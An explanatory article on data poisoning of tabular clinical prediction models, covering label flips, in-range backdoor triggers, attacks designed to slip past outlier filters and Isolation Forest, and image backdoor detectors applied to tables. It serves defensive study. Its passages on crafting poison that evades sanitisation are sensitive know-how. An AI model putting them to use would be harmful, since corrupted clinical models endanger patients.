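# Data poisoning defences for tabular and clinical training data

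## What is data poisoning, and how do clinical tables differ from images?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker can introduce a fault into a model without touching it, by changing some of the examples that someone else will train it on. Researchers first studied the problem in security software such as spam filters, and later mostly in image recognition, where many of the known defences originated. Much medical prediction, however, uses tables with one row per patient, one column per measurement and a final column for the outcome.

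The invented table below shows six intensive-care patients, followed by three rows that an attacker has altered or added. The hospital wants a model that predicts death.

| Row | Age | Admission | Heart rate | Temp. (°C) | Weight (kg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | Emergency | 118 | 38.4 | 82 | 6.1 | Yes |
| 2 | 54 | Planned | 76 | 36.8 | 70 | 1.2 | No |
| 3 | 66 | Planned | 80 | 36.9 | 91 | (empty) | No |
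| 4 | 80 | Emergency | 124 | 35.9 | 64 | 7.4 | Yes |
| 5 | 47 | Emergency | 92 | 37.0 | 77 | 1.6 | No |
| 6 | 62 | Emergency | 101 | 37.6 | 88 | 2.3 | No |
| 4, label flipped | 80 | Emergency | 124 | 35.9 | 64 | 7.4 | **No** |
| 7, added | 58 | Emergency | 88 | 37.1 | 75 | **20.0** | No |
| 1, backdoored | 71 | Emergency | **80** | **37.0** | **70** | 6.1 | **No** |

Lactate rises in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. A least-squares line predicting death from lactate in the genuine rows (leaving out patient 3, who has no result) has a slope of 0.19 per mmol/L. If the attacker flips patient 4's outcome, the slope falls to 0.07. If the attacker instead adds row 7, a survivor with a lactate of 20 mmol/L, the line becomes almost flat, with a slope of 0.003. Least squares penalises the square of each error, so a single point far from the others pulls the line strongly towards itself.

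The altered version of patient 1 has a heart rate of 80, a temperature of 37.0 and a weight of 70 kg. Each value occurs elsewhere in the table, but no genuine patient has all three. Suppose the attacker writes this combination into enough sick patients' rows and marks them all as survivors. The model learns to associate the combination with survival, and its other predictions barely change. When the attacker enters the same three values into a new record, the model predicts survival regardless of the lactate value. The planted behaviour is a backdoor, and the combination of values is its trigger. This is an in-range trigger because it uses only values that normally occur. Rows that an attacker has added or altered are poisoned rows, and their share of the training data is the poisoning rate.

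### What the attacker wants, knows and can write

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, classifies attackers by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be general damage, a wrong prediction for one chosen person, or a backdoor. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) instead separates attacks that alter only the training data from those that also alter an input after deployment. This distinction matters a good deal for a hospital, because a backdoor needs somebody who can write to the record both before training and again when the prediction is due.

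In the standard mathematical form of an attack meant to cause general damage, the attacker chooses changes δ to maximise L(V, θ\*), where θ\* = argmin over θ of ℒ(D ∪ D_p(δ), θ). Here D is the genuine training data, D_p(δ) the poisoned rows, θ\* the parameters that the victim's training arrives at, and L(V, θ\*) the resulting error on clean rows V. The two optimisation problems are nested, because evaluating any candidate poison means working out what the victim would learn from it. Even when the attacker may only flip labels, finding the best set to flip is NP-hard (nobody knows an efficient general method), and Cinà and colleagues note that random flips can fall far short of the optimum. A defence that has withstood only random flips has therefore been tested only against a weak attack.

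An attacker's goal also affects how easy the attack is to detect. In experiments on network-traffic tables, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that label flips mainly caused a broad loss of accuracy, whereas backdoors could strongly redirect predictions with little such loss. Routine validation might therefore catch label flips but is unlikely to catch backdoors.

An attacker's knowledge of the target system can range from complete to slight. A white-box attacker has the training data, the algorithm and the trained parameters. This is often unrealistic, but it is useful for testing defences because it gives the worst case. An attacker who knows less can collect similar data, train a stand-in model on it, and design the poison against that model.

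Some attackers can change only labels. Others can change measurements but not labels, perhaps because a clinician reviews each outcome, and this is called a clean-label attack. Others can add whole rows.

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on health care AI (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), lists patients, practitioners, companies that supply machine-learning services, third parties such as insurers, and ordinary criminals as people or groups who could carry out such attacks in a hospital. The plainest motive is money. The survey cites a US fraud case with 193 defendants, 76 of them doctors, nurse practitioners or other medical professionals, and $1.6 billion in losses. That case is not poisoning, because nobody set out to corrupt a model, but false billing codes can enter records that a model later learns from.

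Chang and colleagues assume that practitioners can control the inputs to a finished model, but they attribute the poisoning of training data mainly to criminals who break in. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, treat routine insider access as the main route. The possible attackers they list include documentation staff, data analysts, research coordinators, a compromised hospital in a network that trains models jointly, and a vendor whose product many hospitals buy. The second view seems more accurate for models trained on health records, since chart entries later become training data. One clinician may therefore be able to write to both the training data and the finished model's inputs, as a backdoor requires, while a data vendor can usually write only to the training data.

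All of this is still conjecture about motive and opportunity. One news search and one web search, both covering the period to 6 December 2026, found no documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning a deployed clinical model. Abtahi and colleagues describe their eight attack scenarios as projections, not incidents, and an interview published by Karolinska Institutet (2026) repeats the point about the most striking one, in which hundreds of recruits attend appointments with scripted histories. Researchers have fabricated clinical datasets, but they did so to get papers published. Cinà and colleagues mention real cases outside medicine, in which users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive statements and extremists submitted mislabelled pictures to distort Google's image search.

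The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful backdoor would look like ordinary model error. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from expert judgement, that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months. They also state that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough for a dataset of any size. The experiments behind that claim used language models, image models and reinforcement-learning agents, so it needs further testing before it can be applied to tables.

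### Measuring an attack when few patients die

Researchers usually evaluate a backdoor by its attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) defines it as (1/m) Σ 1[f(x̂_j) = y_t], where x̂_j is the j-th of m inputs carrying the trigger, f is the poisoned model, y_t is the attacker's chosen answer, and 1[·] is 1 when the model's answer matches y_t and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and it is informative only when compared with the accuracy of a model trained without poison.

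Both numbers can mislead when one outcome is rare. Take a test set of 1,000 intensive-care patients, of whom 115 die. A model that predicts survival for everybody is 88.5% accurate but identifies none of the patients who die. A better model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom die, and is 90.5% accurate. Now suppose that poisoning halves the number of deaths this model catches, from 60 to 30, with the same number of false alarms. Accuracy falls only to 87.5%, which a hospital might attribute to normal monthly variation.

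The attack success rate can mislead in a similar way. If the attacker wants the model to predict "survives", the better model in this example already does so for 900 of the 1,000 patients without a backdoor. Even among the 115 patients who died, it predicts "survives" for 55, or 48%. An evaluation should therefore attack only inputs whose true outcome differs from the attacker's target, and compare the success rate with the rate for an unpoisoned model.

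When one outcome is rare, a common alternative to accuracy is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die (60% for the better model before poisoning, 43% after). Recall is the share of deaths that the model flags (52% before, 26% after). Varying the flagging threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it summarises the model's performance as a number between 0 and 1. Random guessing scores about the death rate, which is 0.115 here. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used a pattern of empty fields as the trigger. They chose the area under the precision-recall curve because deaths made up only 11.5% of their test data.

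The older alternative, the ROC curve, plots recall against the share of survivors flagged by mistake. In the example that share is 40 out of 885, under 5%, which looks excellent even though two in five alarms are false. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make this case against ROC plots for rare outcomes in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. However, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the precision-recall area is not always the better choice under imbalance, and show that it can unduly reward improvements in subgroups where the outcome is more common. For poisoning studies, the precision-recall area is still a much better guide than accuracy, provided the comparison stays within one test set and subgroups are also checked, since an attacker may have targeted them.

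### What sets tables apart

Every pixel in a photograph is the same kind of quantity, and its value can be predicted largely from its neighbours. A clinical row mixes years, degrees, kilograms and categories, each with its own distribution. Software often stores a category such as "admission type" as several columns of zeros and ones, exactly one of which must be 1. An attacker who makes small changes to these columns, as if they were pixels, produces invalid values such as 0.3 in the "emergency" column. Other constraints relate one field to another. For example, diastolic blood pressure must be lower than systolic, and discharge cannot come before admission. Defenders can detect careless forgeries by checking for violations of these constraints.

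Columns also have no natural order. A typical image trigger is a small patch of adjacent pixels, which a defence can search for. Shuffling a table's columns changes nothing of substance, so it doesn't matter which ones are adjacent.

Clinical tables also lack an agreed measure of a change too small to notice. Image researchers limit the change to each pixel or the total change across all pixels. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, call such measures "utterly inappropriate" for health records, giving the example that a patient's blood pressure can swing within hours but their height should not change at all. They instead used the Mahalanobis distance, √(tᵀC⁻¹t), where t is the change to one variable over 48 hours and C describes how much that variable normally varies and how its values at different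 hours vary together. A change that follows the usual pattern therefore has a small distance. They capped the distance at 2, whereas random noise would average 6.89.

A backdoor attack that poisoned less than 5% of the data succeeded 97% of the time on average across three kinds of model predicting death in intensive care. The proposed distance measure is sensible, but it treats each variable separately, so it doesn't prevent a trigger from pushing diastolic pressure above systolic. The argument that the attack was hard to spot relied mainly on how the altered records looked when plotted.

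In-range triggers avoid the difficulty by using common values. Pleiter and colleagues took the three most influential columns of a table, set each to its most frequent value, and checked that no clean row already had that combination. In most of their tests, the attack success rate was close to 100% at poisoning rates of 3% or less. Their main tables covered forests, particle physics, loans and astronomy, so the result shows what is possible on tidy tabular data but leaves open whether the attack would work as well on clinical records. Clinical evidence is generally thin. Chang and colleagues found that 41.1% of the security research they surveyed concerned diagnosis from images, while 2% concerned disease risk prediction.

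Neural networks dominate image recognition, but on tables they compete with tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) describes tree ensembles as strong and widely adopted in health care and finance. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, compared the main model families on 3,030 tables and found that none dominated. *FTFM* (2026) reports that a tabular foundation model, a pretrained model that predicts a new row from labelled rows supplied with it, ranked in the top three of 72 methods. Pleiter and colleagues backdoored XGBoost as well, so tree ensembles are also vulnerable to poisoning. Many backdoor detectors don't work on them, because these detectors examine a neural network's internal activations, which trees don't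 have.

Benchmark tables are cleaner than hospital ones, and benchmark practice cleans them further. Jiang and colleagues replaced every missing number with its column's average and clipped continuous columns to the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. That is reasonable for a fair race between models, but it removes much of what makes clinical data awkward to defend:

- Fields go missing, often because a clinician saw no reason to order the test, so the gap itself carries information about the patient (informative missingness), and software then fills it with an estimate or a default (imputation).
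- People and machines make honest mistakes, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit in a Celsius column or a wrong diagnosis code, and these miscoded values can look just like tampering.
- Recording habits shift when a hospital changes its software, its codes or its patients, so that last year's normal row is this year's oddity (dataset shift).

All three occur in MIMIC-III, the database used in both backdoor studies by Joe and colleagues. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) assembled it from the routine records of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and describe it in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. It covers 38,597 adult patients in intensive care between 2001 and 2012, and 11.5% of the adult hospital admissions ended in death. The hospital used two record systems during that period, and they stored fluid intake so differently that the team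 could not merge the two sets of tables. To protect privacy, the team shifted the birth dates of patients over 89, who now appear to be more than 300 years old. A defence that deletes records with impossible values would therefore remove these genuine patients.

To predict death, researchers commonly reduce MIMIC-III to 17 measurements over the first 48 hours of a stay. That gives 816 cells per patient, about 57% of them empty. MIMIC-IV, a larger successor, covers 2008 to 2019 and about 73,000 intensive-care stays, according to *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data*.

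### The families of defence

Cinà and colleagues sort defences into six families: cleaning the training data, training robustly, inspecting the finished model, repairing it, reconstructing the trigger, and screening inputs at prediction time. The last four target backdoors or other planted faults in a finished model, so it is convenient to group them as backdoor detectors. Certified defences should be treated separately because they come with a proof. Abtahi and colleagues also consider provenance, the record of where data came from and who changed them.

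Some of these methods require control of training or access to the model's parameters, which a hospital that buys its model from a vendor may not have. Others require a separate set of rows known to be clean. Researchers can easily get such rows in a laboratory, but in a hospital the "clean" rows usually come from the same staff and software as the suspect ones.

| Family | What the defender does | What must hold for it to work |
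|---|---|---|
| Outlier filter | Removes unusual rows before training | Poisoned rows look unusual and genuine rows do not |
| Robust fitting | Limits the pull of any one row, or of rows that fit badly | Poisoned rows are few, and genuine rows agree with one another |
| Backdoor detector | Looks for signs of a trigger in the model or its inputs | The backdoor leaves a mark that ordinary patterns in the data do not |
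| Certified defence | Proves that a stated number of poisoned rows cannot change a prediction | The attacker controls no more rows than that number |
| Provenance check | Traces each row to its source and its editors | The record is complete and honest, and authorised writers enter true values |

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and tries to make its entry in the right-hand column false. Evading an outlier filter requires rows built from common values, while evading a provenance check may require only a legitimate login.

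## Can outlier filters find poisoned rows?

Outlier filters delete unusual-looking rows before training. They rely on the assumption that an attacker has to add such rows to change the model much, because poisoned rows that closely resemble genuine ones should have little effect. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) described this reasoning in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* and defeated five filters that rely on it.

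With most outlier filters, the defender computes a summary of the training data, such as the average row for each outcome, and uses it to score how unusual each row is. The defender then deletes the highest-scoring rows, for example the top 5% for each outcome, and trains the model on the rest. The summary usually comes from data that already contain the poison, so an attacker may be able to distort the filter as well as the model.

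### How the filters score a row

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, define two filters that use class centres. A class centre is the average of all rows with the same outcome. The sphere filter keeps a row if it lies close enough to the centre of its own class:

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

Here x is the row written as a list of numbers, y is its recorded outcome, μ_y is the centre of that class, and r_y is the largest distance allowed. The slab filter ignores every direction except the line joining the two centres. It keeps a row if

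|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_₋y⟩| ≤ s_y

where μ_₋y is the centre of the other class and s_y is the limit. The angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

Patient 4 in the previous section's invented table died, but the attacker has changed the outcome to "survived". They had a heart rate of 124 beats per minute, a lactate of 7.4 mmol/L and a weight of 64 kg. Suppose that in a larger table survivors average 84 beats per minute, 1.4 mmol/L and 80 kg, while patients who died average 104 beats per minute, 5.4 mmol/L and 80 kg. The columns have different units, so we divide heart rates by 20, lactates by 2 and weights by 16 to put them on a similar scale. Patient 4's row is then (2, 3, −1) relative to the survivors' average.

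The sphere score is √(2² + 3² + 1²), about 3.7. The survivors' centre minus the other centre is (−1, −2, 0), so the slab score is |2 × (−1) + 3 × (−2) + (−1) × 0|, or 8. For comparison, the table below includes a genuine survivor who weighs 144 kg and is otherwise average.

| Row, recorded as "survived" | Position relative to survivors' centre | Sphere score (limit 3.9) | Slab score (limit 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
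| Patient 4, label flipped | (2, 3, −1) | 3.7, kept | 8, deleted |
| Genuine patient of 144 kg | (0, 0, 4) | 4.0, deleted | 0, kept |

With these limits, the sphere filter deletes the wrong patient's row. It gives weight the same importance as lactate, although weight has nothing to do with survival in this example. If the defender left weight in grams, the sphere score would depend almost entirely on weight.

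The nearest-neighbour filter scores a row by its distance to its k-th closest neighbour rather than to a centre, so an isolated row gets a high score. Koh and colleagues used the fifth-closest neighbour.

To apply the training-loss filter, the defender trains a provisional model on all the data, including the poison, and deletes the rows that the model fits worst. With a linear model, this resembles the slab filter, except that training determines which direction matters. Patient 4, whose label was flipped, would probably have a high loss, because a model trained mostly on genuine patients would predict death at a lactate of 7.4.

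Singular-value decomposition finds the few directions along which the rows vary most. For example, systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure tend to rise and fall together, so a single direction can describe most of the variation in all three. The filter reconstructs each row x from these directions alone and scores it by the size of the error, ‖(I − ββᵀ)x‖, where the columns of β are the directions and I is the identity matrix. A row whose three pressures do not fit the usual pattern gets a high score.

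Isolation Forest builds many random trees. Each tree repeatedly cuts a random column at a random point between the lowest and highest values present, until each row is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual rows end up alone after few cuts, so rows that need fewer cuts on average get higher outlier scores. In the invented table, the attacker's row 7 has a lactate of 20, and the genuine values run from 1.2 to 7.4. A random cut on lactate has a 67% chance of falling between 7.4 and 20 and isolating row 7 immediately.

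DBSCAN is a clustering method that also works as a filter. The defender chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. Any row with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core row. Core rows within the radius of one another join the same cluster, along with any other rows within the radius of a core row. DBSCAN labels the remaining rows as noise, and the defender deletes them. The defender doesn't choose in advance how many rows to delete, so a radius that is too small can remove much of the table.

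### Early success

Outlier filters worked well against early mathematically optimised attacks. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested them in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, using spam e-mails and images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. The attacks chose poisoned rows to maximise a linear classifier's error, and the only restriction was that each value stay within its column's permitted range. A linear model's loss grows as a mislabelled row moves further out, so the attacks tended to place poisoned rows near the edge of that range, far from any genuine row.

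When poisoned rows made up 20% of the training set, error on the spam data rose from 11.2% to 19.5%, and a nearest-neighbour filter brought it back to 11.4%. On the digit data, error rose from 3.7% to 39.1%, and most of the filters brought it down to between 7% and 8%, still about twice the clean figure. No filter was best on both datasets. The filter that did best on the spam data, which compares the density around each row with the density around its neighbours, did worst on the digit data.

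Paudice and colleagues gave the defender an advantage by fitting their filters to separate data that they knew to be clean. These trusted sets were as large as the training sets (200 e-mails each, or 800 images each). The researchers wrote that a defender would need to curate a small fraction of the data, which would be realistic for many organisations, but their experiments used considerably more.

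Flipped labels were harder to find. With random flips at 20%, the error on the spam data was 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one. A flipped row contains the word counts of a real e-mail, so only their pairing with the label is unusual. The same would be true of a real patient's record if somebody changed the outcome.

### Bounding the damage

Testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Steinhardt and colleagues had already tried to deal with this in 2017 by calculating how much damage any attack could do. Let F be the set of rows that the filter would keep. The attacker picks poisoned rows D_p from F, and the defender then fits the model θ that minimises the total loss L on the genuine rows D_c and the poison together. With n genuine rows, the worst case is

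M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

Loss is never negative, so the loss on all the rows is at least as large as the loss on the genuine ones. M is therefore an approximate ceiling on the model's loss on new data, provided that two assumptions hold:

- The dataset is large enough, and the model constrained enough, for loss on the training rows to be close to loss on new rows.
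- Outliers among the genuine rows have little effect on the model, so deleting them does little harm.

The algorithm for estimating M repeatedly finds the permitted row that the current model fits worst, then adjusts the model to fit that row better. Each model's loss on the genuine rows plus ε times its loss on the worst permitted row is an upper bound on M, where ε is the number of poisoned rows divided by the number of genuine ones. The worst rows found also form an actual attack. If the loss it causes is close to the upper bound, a better attack could raise the loss only slightly.

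Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class centres, which no real defender has. They combined the sphere and slab filters and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a gap as possible. With poison equal to 30% of the genuine rows, they calculated an upper limit on error of 7% for handwritten digits and 10% for a set of dog and fish images. The strongest attacks they ran produced only 4% error. Film reviews were much easier to attack, as poison equal to 3% of the genuine reviews raised the error from 12% to 23% even though the filter still had the true centres.

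When the defender estimated the class centres from the poisoned data, the image datasets remained safe at 5% poison or less. At 30%, the attack raised the error on the digit dataset from 1% to 40%. It placed most of the poison at a single location, which shifted one class centre and rotated the line between the two centres. The slab filter then measured distance in the wrong direction and kept rows it would otherwise have deleted.

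Both assumptions are doubtful for intensive-care records. When only about one patient in nine dies, the model learns about deaths from relatively few rows, so its training loss may be a poor guide to its performance on new patients who die. The most extreme genuine rows often belong to the sickest patients, and deleting them could change the model substantially. Recording errors create other outliers that are not poisoned. Steinhardt and colleagues tested no clinical data, and they presented the bound as a tool for comparing defences at the design stage because calculating it requires clean data.

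### How coordinated poison defeated the filters

Koh and colleagues designed attacks to pass the sphere, slab, nearest-neighbour, training-loss and singular-value filters. They added poison equal to 3% of the genuine rows, and each filter deleted 5% of each class. Error still rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on a film review dataset. They ran the filters one at a time, and these figures are for whichever filter limited the damage most.

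The attacks rely on placing many poisoned rows very close together. A group of six or more near-identical rows passes the nearest-neighbour filter because each row's fifth-nearest neighbour is another poisoned row. The provisional model is also more likely to fit a concentrated group, which lowers the group's training loss, and the group can pull one of the main directions of the singular-value decomposition towards itself.

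Koh and colleagues proved that clustering poisoned rows need not weaken an attack. They considered two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, with a fixed filter whose permitted region for each class has no dents or holes. In that setting, an attacker who can produce a model with many different poisoned rows can also produce it with copies of just two, one for each class. Deleting exact duplicates would not help much, since the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

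A small amount of poison hardly moves the class centres, so concentrating it is not enough to defeat the sphere and slab filters. The attacks therefore treat the filters' limits as constraints and search for the most damaging rows within them. In the two most effective attacks, the attacker picks a bad model for the defender to learn. This decoy has a high error on test data but fits the genuine training rows fairly well, so a small amount of poison may be enough to make it the best fit overall. The attacker then looks for permitted rows that would lead training towards the decoy. Because the attacker knows the decoy, the search can also exclude any row that the decoy would fit badly, which gets the poison past the training-loss filter. One version took 27 seconds to produce an attack that raised error on the Enron data to 17%.

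The sphere filter was essential because, without some limit on distance, an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points. Removing the nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters from the comparison would have made no difference.

The attacker in these experiments knew the genuine training data, the test data and the training procedure. When the defender trained the model differently than the attacker expected, the training-loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the other filters did not. The experiments also covered only linear models trained on text and images.

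The attacks barely affected the handwritten digits, so it matters which dataset a clinical table most resembles. Steinhardt and colleagues suggested that a dataset is easier to attack when it has many irrelevant columns and poorly separated classes. The digits have about 17 rows per column and two clearly distinct classes, while the film reviews have more than three columns per row. The MIMIC-III mortality data have 21,139 patients and 816 cells per patient, or about 26 rows per column. That ratio should make them harder to attack, but patients who die and patients who survive overlap much more than ones and sevens do, which should make them easier to attack. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without running the attacks.

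### Looking for poison that is too close together

If concentrated poison defeats the usual filters, a defender can look for rows that are suspiciously close to one another. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, used this approach against Beta Poisoning, an attack published in 2021. The attacker combines several genuine rows from one class into a weighted sum, adjusts the weights to make the result as typical of that class as possible, and then gives it the opposite label. These poisoned rows form a tight cluster near the centre of the class they imitate.

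One of the four defences by Gulciftci and Gursoy reverses the nearest-neighbour filter and flags a row if its average distance to its neighbours is too small. Another flags a row that is too close to the centre of the class that does not match its label. Both found every poisoned image in two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with no false alarms. A third defence, which groups rows by their distance from that centre, did almost as well. The fourth compares the majority label among a row's closest neighbours with the majority in a group twice as large, and between 38% and 46% of the rows it flagged were not poisoned.

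Gulciftci and Gursoy obtained the perfect scores after choosing each threshold to maximise accuracy, which requires knowing which rows are poisoned. They set the poisoning rate at 20% and defined a row's neighbours as the closest 10% of the dataset, so there were enough poisoned rows to fill each poisoned row's neighbourhood. At a rate of 3%, at least 70% of those neighbours would have to be genuine, and the average distance to them would be less distinctive. They did not test an adaptive attacker, who could spread the poisoned rows out.

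The second rule also looks unsuitable for intensive care. It would flag patients who survive despite measurements typical of those who die, and a model trained without them would overestimate the risk of death for similar patients.

### Backdoors in tables

The attacks discussed so far aim to cause general damage, so they have to shift a model's predictions on ordinary inputs. A backdoor doesn't have to do this, and an in-range trigger consists entirely of ordinary values. This weakens the argument that rows that look harmless are harmless.

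In 2021, Joe and colleagues attacked intensive-care records with a trigger that followed the data's own statistics. For each of 17 measurements, they calculated how the values at 48 successive hours varied together across patients. They then drew a random 48-hour series with the same pattern of variation, which was therefore nearly constant for stable measurements, and scaled it down. They added the same 17 series to every poisoned record, leaving empty cells empty, and changed the record's outcome.

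Two simpler ways of generating the noise produced unnatural-looking data. Adding independent noise at each hour made stable measurements fluctuate from hour to hour, which a simple check could detect. The other method used noise that followed the joint variation of all 816 cells, and it probably failed because it required estimating far more correlations than the data could reliably support.

A rough calculation suggests that a distance filter might struggle to detect the attack, which is capped at a Mahalanobis distance of 2. If a measurement follows a bell curve, a genuine patient's 48-hour series typically lies about 6.9 units from the average series. Adding 2 units unrelated to that series increases the distance to about 7.2, but the standard deviation of genuine patients' distances is about 0.7. A filter that combined all 17 measurements would have a better chance, because the small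 increases add up while much of the random variation cancels out. Joe and colleagues did not run any outlier filter.

Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) tested outlier filters against *CatBack*, their backdoor attack on tabular data. CatBack converts categories to numbers, then optimises a single shift that it adds to every poisoned row. They poisoned 2% of each of two datasets. ACI contains US census records for predicting income, and CovType contains measurements for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. The table below compares their counts with those expected from random flagging.

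| Table and filter | Rows flagged | Poisoned rows caught | Expected by chance | Poisoning rate after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI, Isolation Forest | 520 of 26,048 (2%) | 0 of 520 | 10 | 2.0% |
| ACI, DBSCAN | 14,298 of 26,048 (55%) | 94 of 520 (18%) | 285 | 3.6% |
| CovType, Isolation Forest | 9,296 of 464,809 (2%) | 0 of 9,296 | 186 | 2.0% |
| CovType, DBSCAN | 65,202 of 464,809 (14%) | 2,123 of 9,296 (23%) | 1,304 | 1.8% |

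Isolation Forest did worse than random guessing on both tables. In ACI, it flagged 520 rows and missed all 520 poisoned ones. The chance of this happening with random flagging is about 1 in 40,000, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The filter flagged exactly as many rows as were poisoned, which suggests that Tajalli and colleagues set it to the true poisoning rate, an advantage a real defender would lack.

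DBSCAN deleted more than half the genuine rows in ACI but less than a fifth of the poisoned ones, so the poisoning rate in the remaining data nearly doubled. The filter was probably badly tuned, since it treated most of a census table as noise, and another radius might give a different result.

On CovType, DBSCAN did better than chance, but it deleted about 30 genuine rows for each poisoned one. (Tajalli and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.0143. Their counts give 0.057, which is still very low.) DBSCAN caught 23% of the poisoned rows, which probably would not have stopped the attack. It left a poisoning rate of 1.8%, and in their other experiments on CovType, a rate of 1% was enough for the attack to succeed more than 99.8% of the time.

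Tajalli and colleagues also uploaded poisoned tables to Google's Vertex AI, a commercial service that trains models automatically and includes outlier detection in its preprocessing. They tried five tables, none of them clinical. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on every table, and the service gave no warning.

The most likely explanation for the Isolation Forest result is that the poisoned rows were more typical than the genuine ones. When CatBack optimises its shift, it penalises poisoned rows for being far from each column's most common value. It also keeps every value within the column's normal range. Most real people have something unusual about them, such as a rare occupation or a very high investment income, and Isolation Forest can separate them from the rest with a few cuts on those columns. If the attack replaces some of these values with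 common ones, the row becomes harder to isolate. Tajalli and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly by removing the penalty and running the filters again.

The same thing can happen with a much simpler trigger. Patient 1 in the invented table died, with a heart rate of 118, a lactate of 6.1 and a weight of 82 kg. If the attacker changes only the outcome to "survived", the slab score is 6.4, above the limit of 6, so the filter deletes the row. In the backdoored version, the attacker also changes the heart rate to 80 and the weight to 70 kg. A heart rate of 80 is close to the survivors' average, so the slab score falls to 4.5 and the filter keeps the row.

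## Do defences built for images work on tables?

The backdoored version of patient 1 passes the slab filter because the row looks ordinary. Image recognition researchers have developed another way to find backdoors, by examining the trained network. A backdoored network must process triggered inputs differently from other inputs, and this may leave a trace even when the trigger consists of common values.

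Researchers have tried four image defences on tables: Spectral Signatures, Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix. All four were designed for neural networks, which pass each input through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron outputs a number called its activation, and the activations in one layer make up the network's internal representation of the input.

### What each defence assumes

Spectral Signatures looks for training rows with an unusual internal representation. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, set out the steps. The defender trains a network on all the data, including any poison. For each class, the defender averages the rows' representations and finds the direction v along which they vary most around that average. Each row j then gets the score

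τ_j = ((R(x_j) − R̂) · v)²

where R(x_j) is the row's representation and R̂ is the class average. The defender deletes the highest-scoring rows, usually 1.5 times as many as the suspected number of poisoned ones, and trains again.

The singular-value filter in the previous section deletes rows that the main directions describe badly. Spectral Signatures instead deletes the rows furthest along the main direction, on the assumption that this direction separates poisoned rows from clean ones (*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey).

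Whether the assumption holds depends on how much poison there is and how far it lies from the genuine data. Suppose poisoned rows make up a share p of the patients labelled "survived", and their average representation lies a distance D from that of the genuine rows. The poison adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the line between the two averages. With D = 10, that is 2.9 at a share of 3% and 1.0 at a share of 1%. If genuine survivors vary more than this in some other respect, such as severity of illness, v will mostly follow that instead. The filter will then delete the genuine survivors who differ most from the average and leave most of the poison in place.

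Even on images, results vary widely. *RPP* (2026), a study of poison detection, tested Spectral Signatures against ten attacks. The method detected 93% of the poisoned images in an attack that stamps the same patch on every picture, but only 12% in the hardest attack.

Fine-Pruning tries to repair the network, assuming that the backdoor relies on neurons that clean inputs hardly activate. The defender feeds clean rows through the network, removes the least active neurons, and then trains the rest a little further on clean rows to recover lost accuracy. If the backdoor and the ordinary task use the same neurons, removing them damages both.

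Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut into the attacker's target class. For each class in turn, the defender searches for the smallest change that would make the network assign almost any clean input to that class. The change has the form

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where the mask m determines how far to overwrite each pixel and Δ contains the replacement values. The search minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the total size of the mask. A class with a backdoor should need a much smaller mask than the others, because the attacker's trigger already does the job. Wang and colleagues assumed that triggers are small and that most classes have no backdoor. They tested six backdoored image models with between 10 and 2,622 classes. All six had anomaly scores above 3, while the clean versions stayed below the threshold of 2.

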